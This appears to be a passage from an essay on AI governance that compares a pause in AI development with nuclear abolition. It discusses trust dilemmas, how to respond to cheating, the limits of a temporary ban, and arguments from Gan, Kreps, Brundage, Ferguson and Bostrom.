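They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Gan's example is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats successfully does better than one that complies. Which description fits depends largely on what leaders believe about the danger. A president who thinks that engineers can easily control advanced AI will think it worth cheating to get. Evidence that convinced both governments of the risk could therefore protect a pause as much as another team of inspectors would.

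The same uncertainty makes it harder to respond to a cheat. Bollfrass could argue that if one state rearmed after abolition, others would follow and the world would return to deterrence. But if a country responded to a secret AI project by restarting its own, there would be two hurried projects instead of one, and either could go wrong.

A pause has one advantage over abolition, because safety research during the pause could make the AI that followed less dangerous. Time without nuclear weapons might improve relations between governments, but it would not make a rebuilt bomb any less destructive. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the ordinary pace would cut the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. This figure comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk, and nobody has measured it.

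### A ban that is meant to end

If every state honoured a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, nobody would rebuild them and the rearmament race Schelling described would not happen. An AI pause could end in a dangerous jump in capabilities even if everyone honoured it, and better inspections would not prevent this. Governments could at least prepare for the date when the pause ends, whereas they could not know in advance when a crisis might lead states to rearm.

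A short ban also has to survive fewer crises. If a serious crisis came once every 25 years on average, a five-year pause would have an 18 percent chance of facing at least one, and a fifty-year ban would have an 86 percent chance. But a pause that governments kept extending would come to resemble nuclear abolition, except that it might become easier to break over time.

### The missing resting point

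Schelling preferred deterrence partly because it had lasted for six decades. Critics of a pause are comparing it with continued AI development, which is much less settled. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, limited only by money and physics. Steady progress may be safer than a sudden jump, but it still produces systems that nobody has lived with before, so even if the AI of 2026 proves manageable, that won't show that the AI of 2028 will be.

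Some writers think the stable point lies ahead. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments could badly misjudge each other. Faster and more open development might shorten that period. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a government that feared losing the race would have good reason to become more secretive.

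Bostrom objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it with a risky operation for severe heart disease, where waiting is dangerous too. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a pause as free of risk. But surgeons know roughly how often a heart operation succeeds, and nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence.

The lack of a track record does not prove that unpaused AI development would end badly. Nuclear deterrence also had little history in 1960, and Schelling became more confident in it only after decades of experience. But a critic of an AI pause who wants to make the same kind of argument needs evidence from outside the nuclear case that continuing development is safe.
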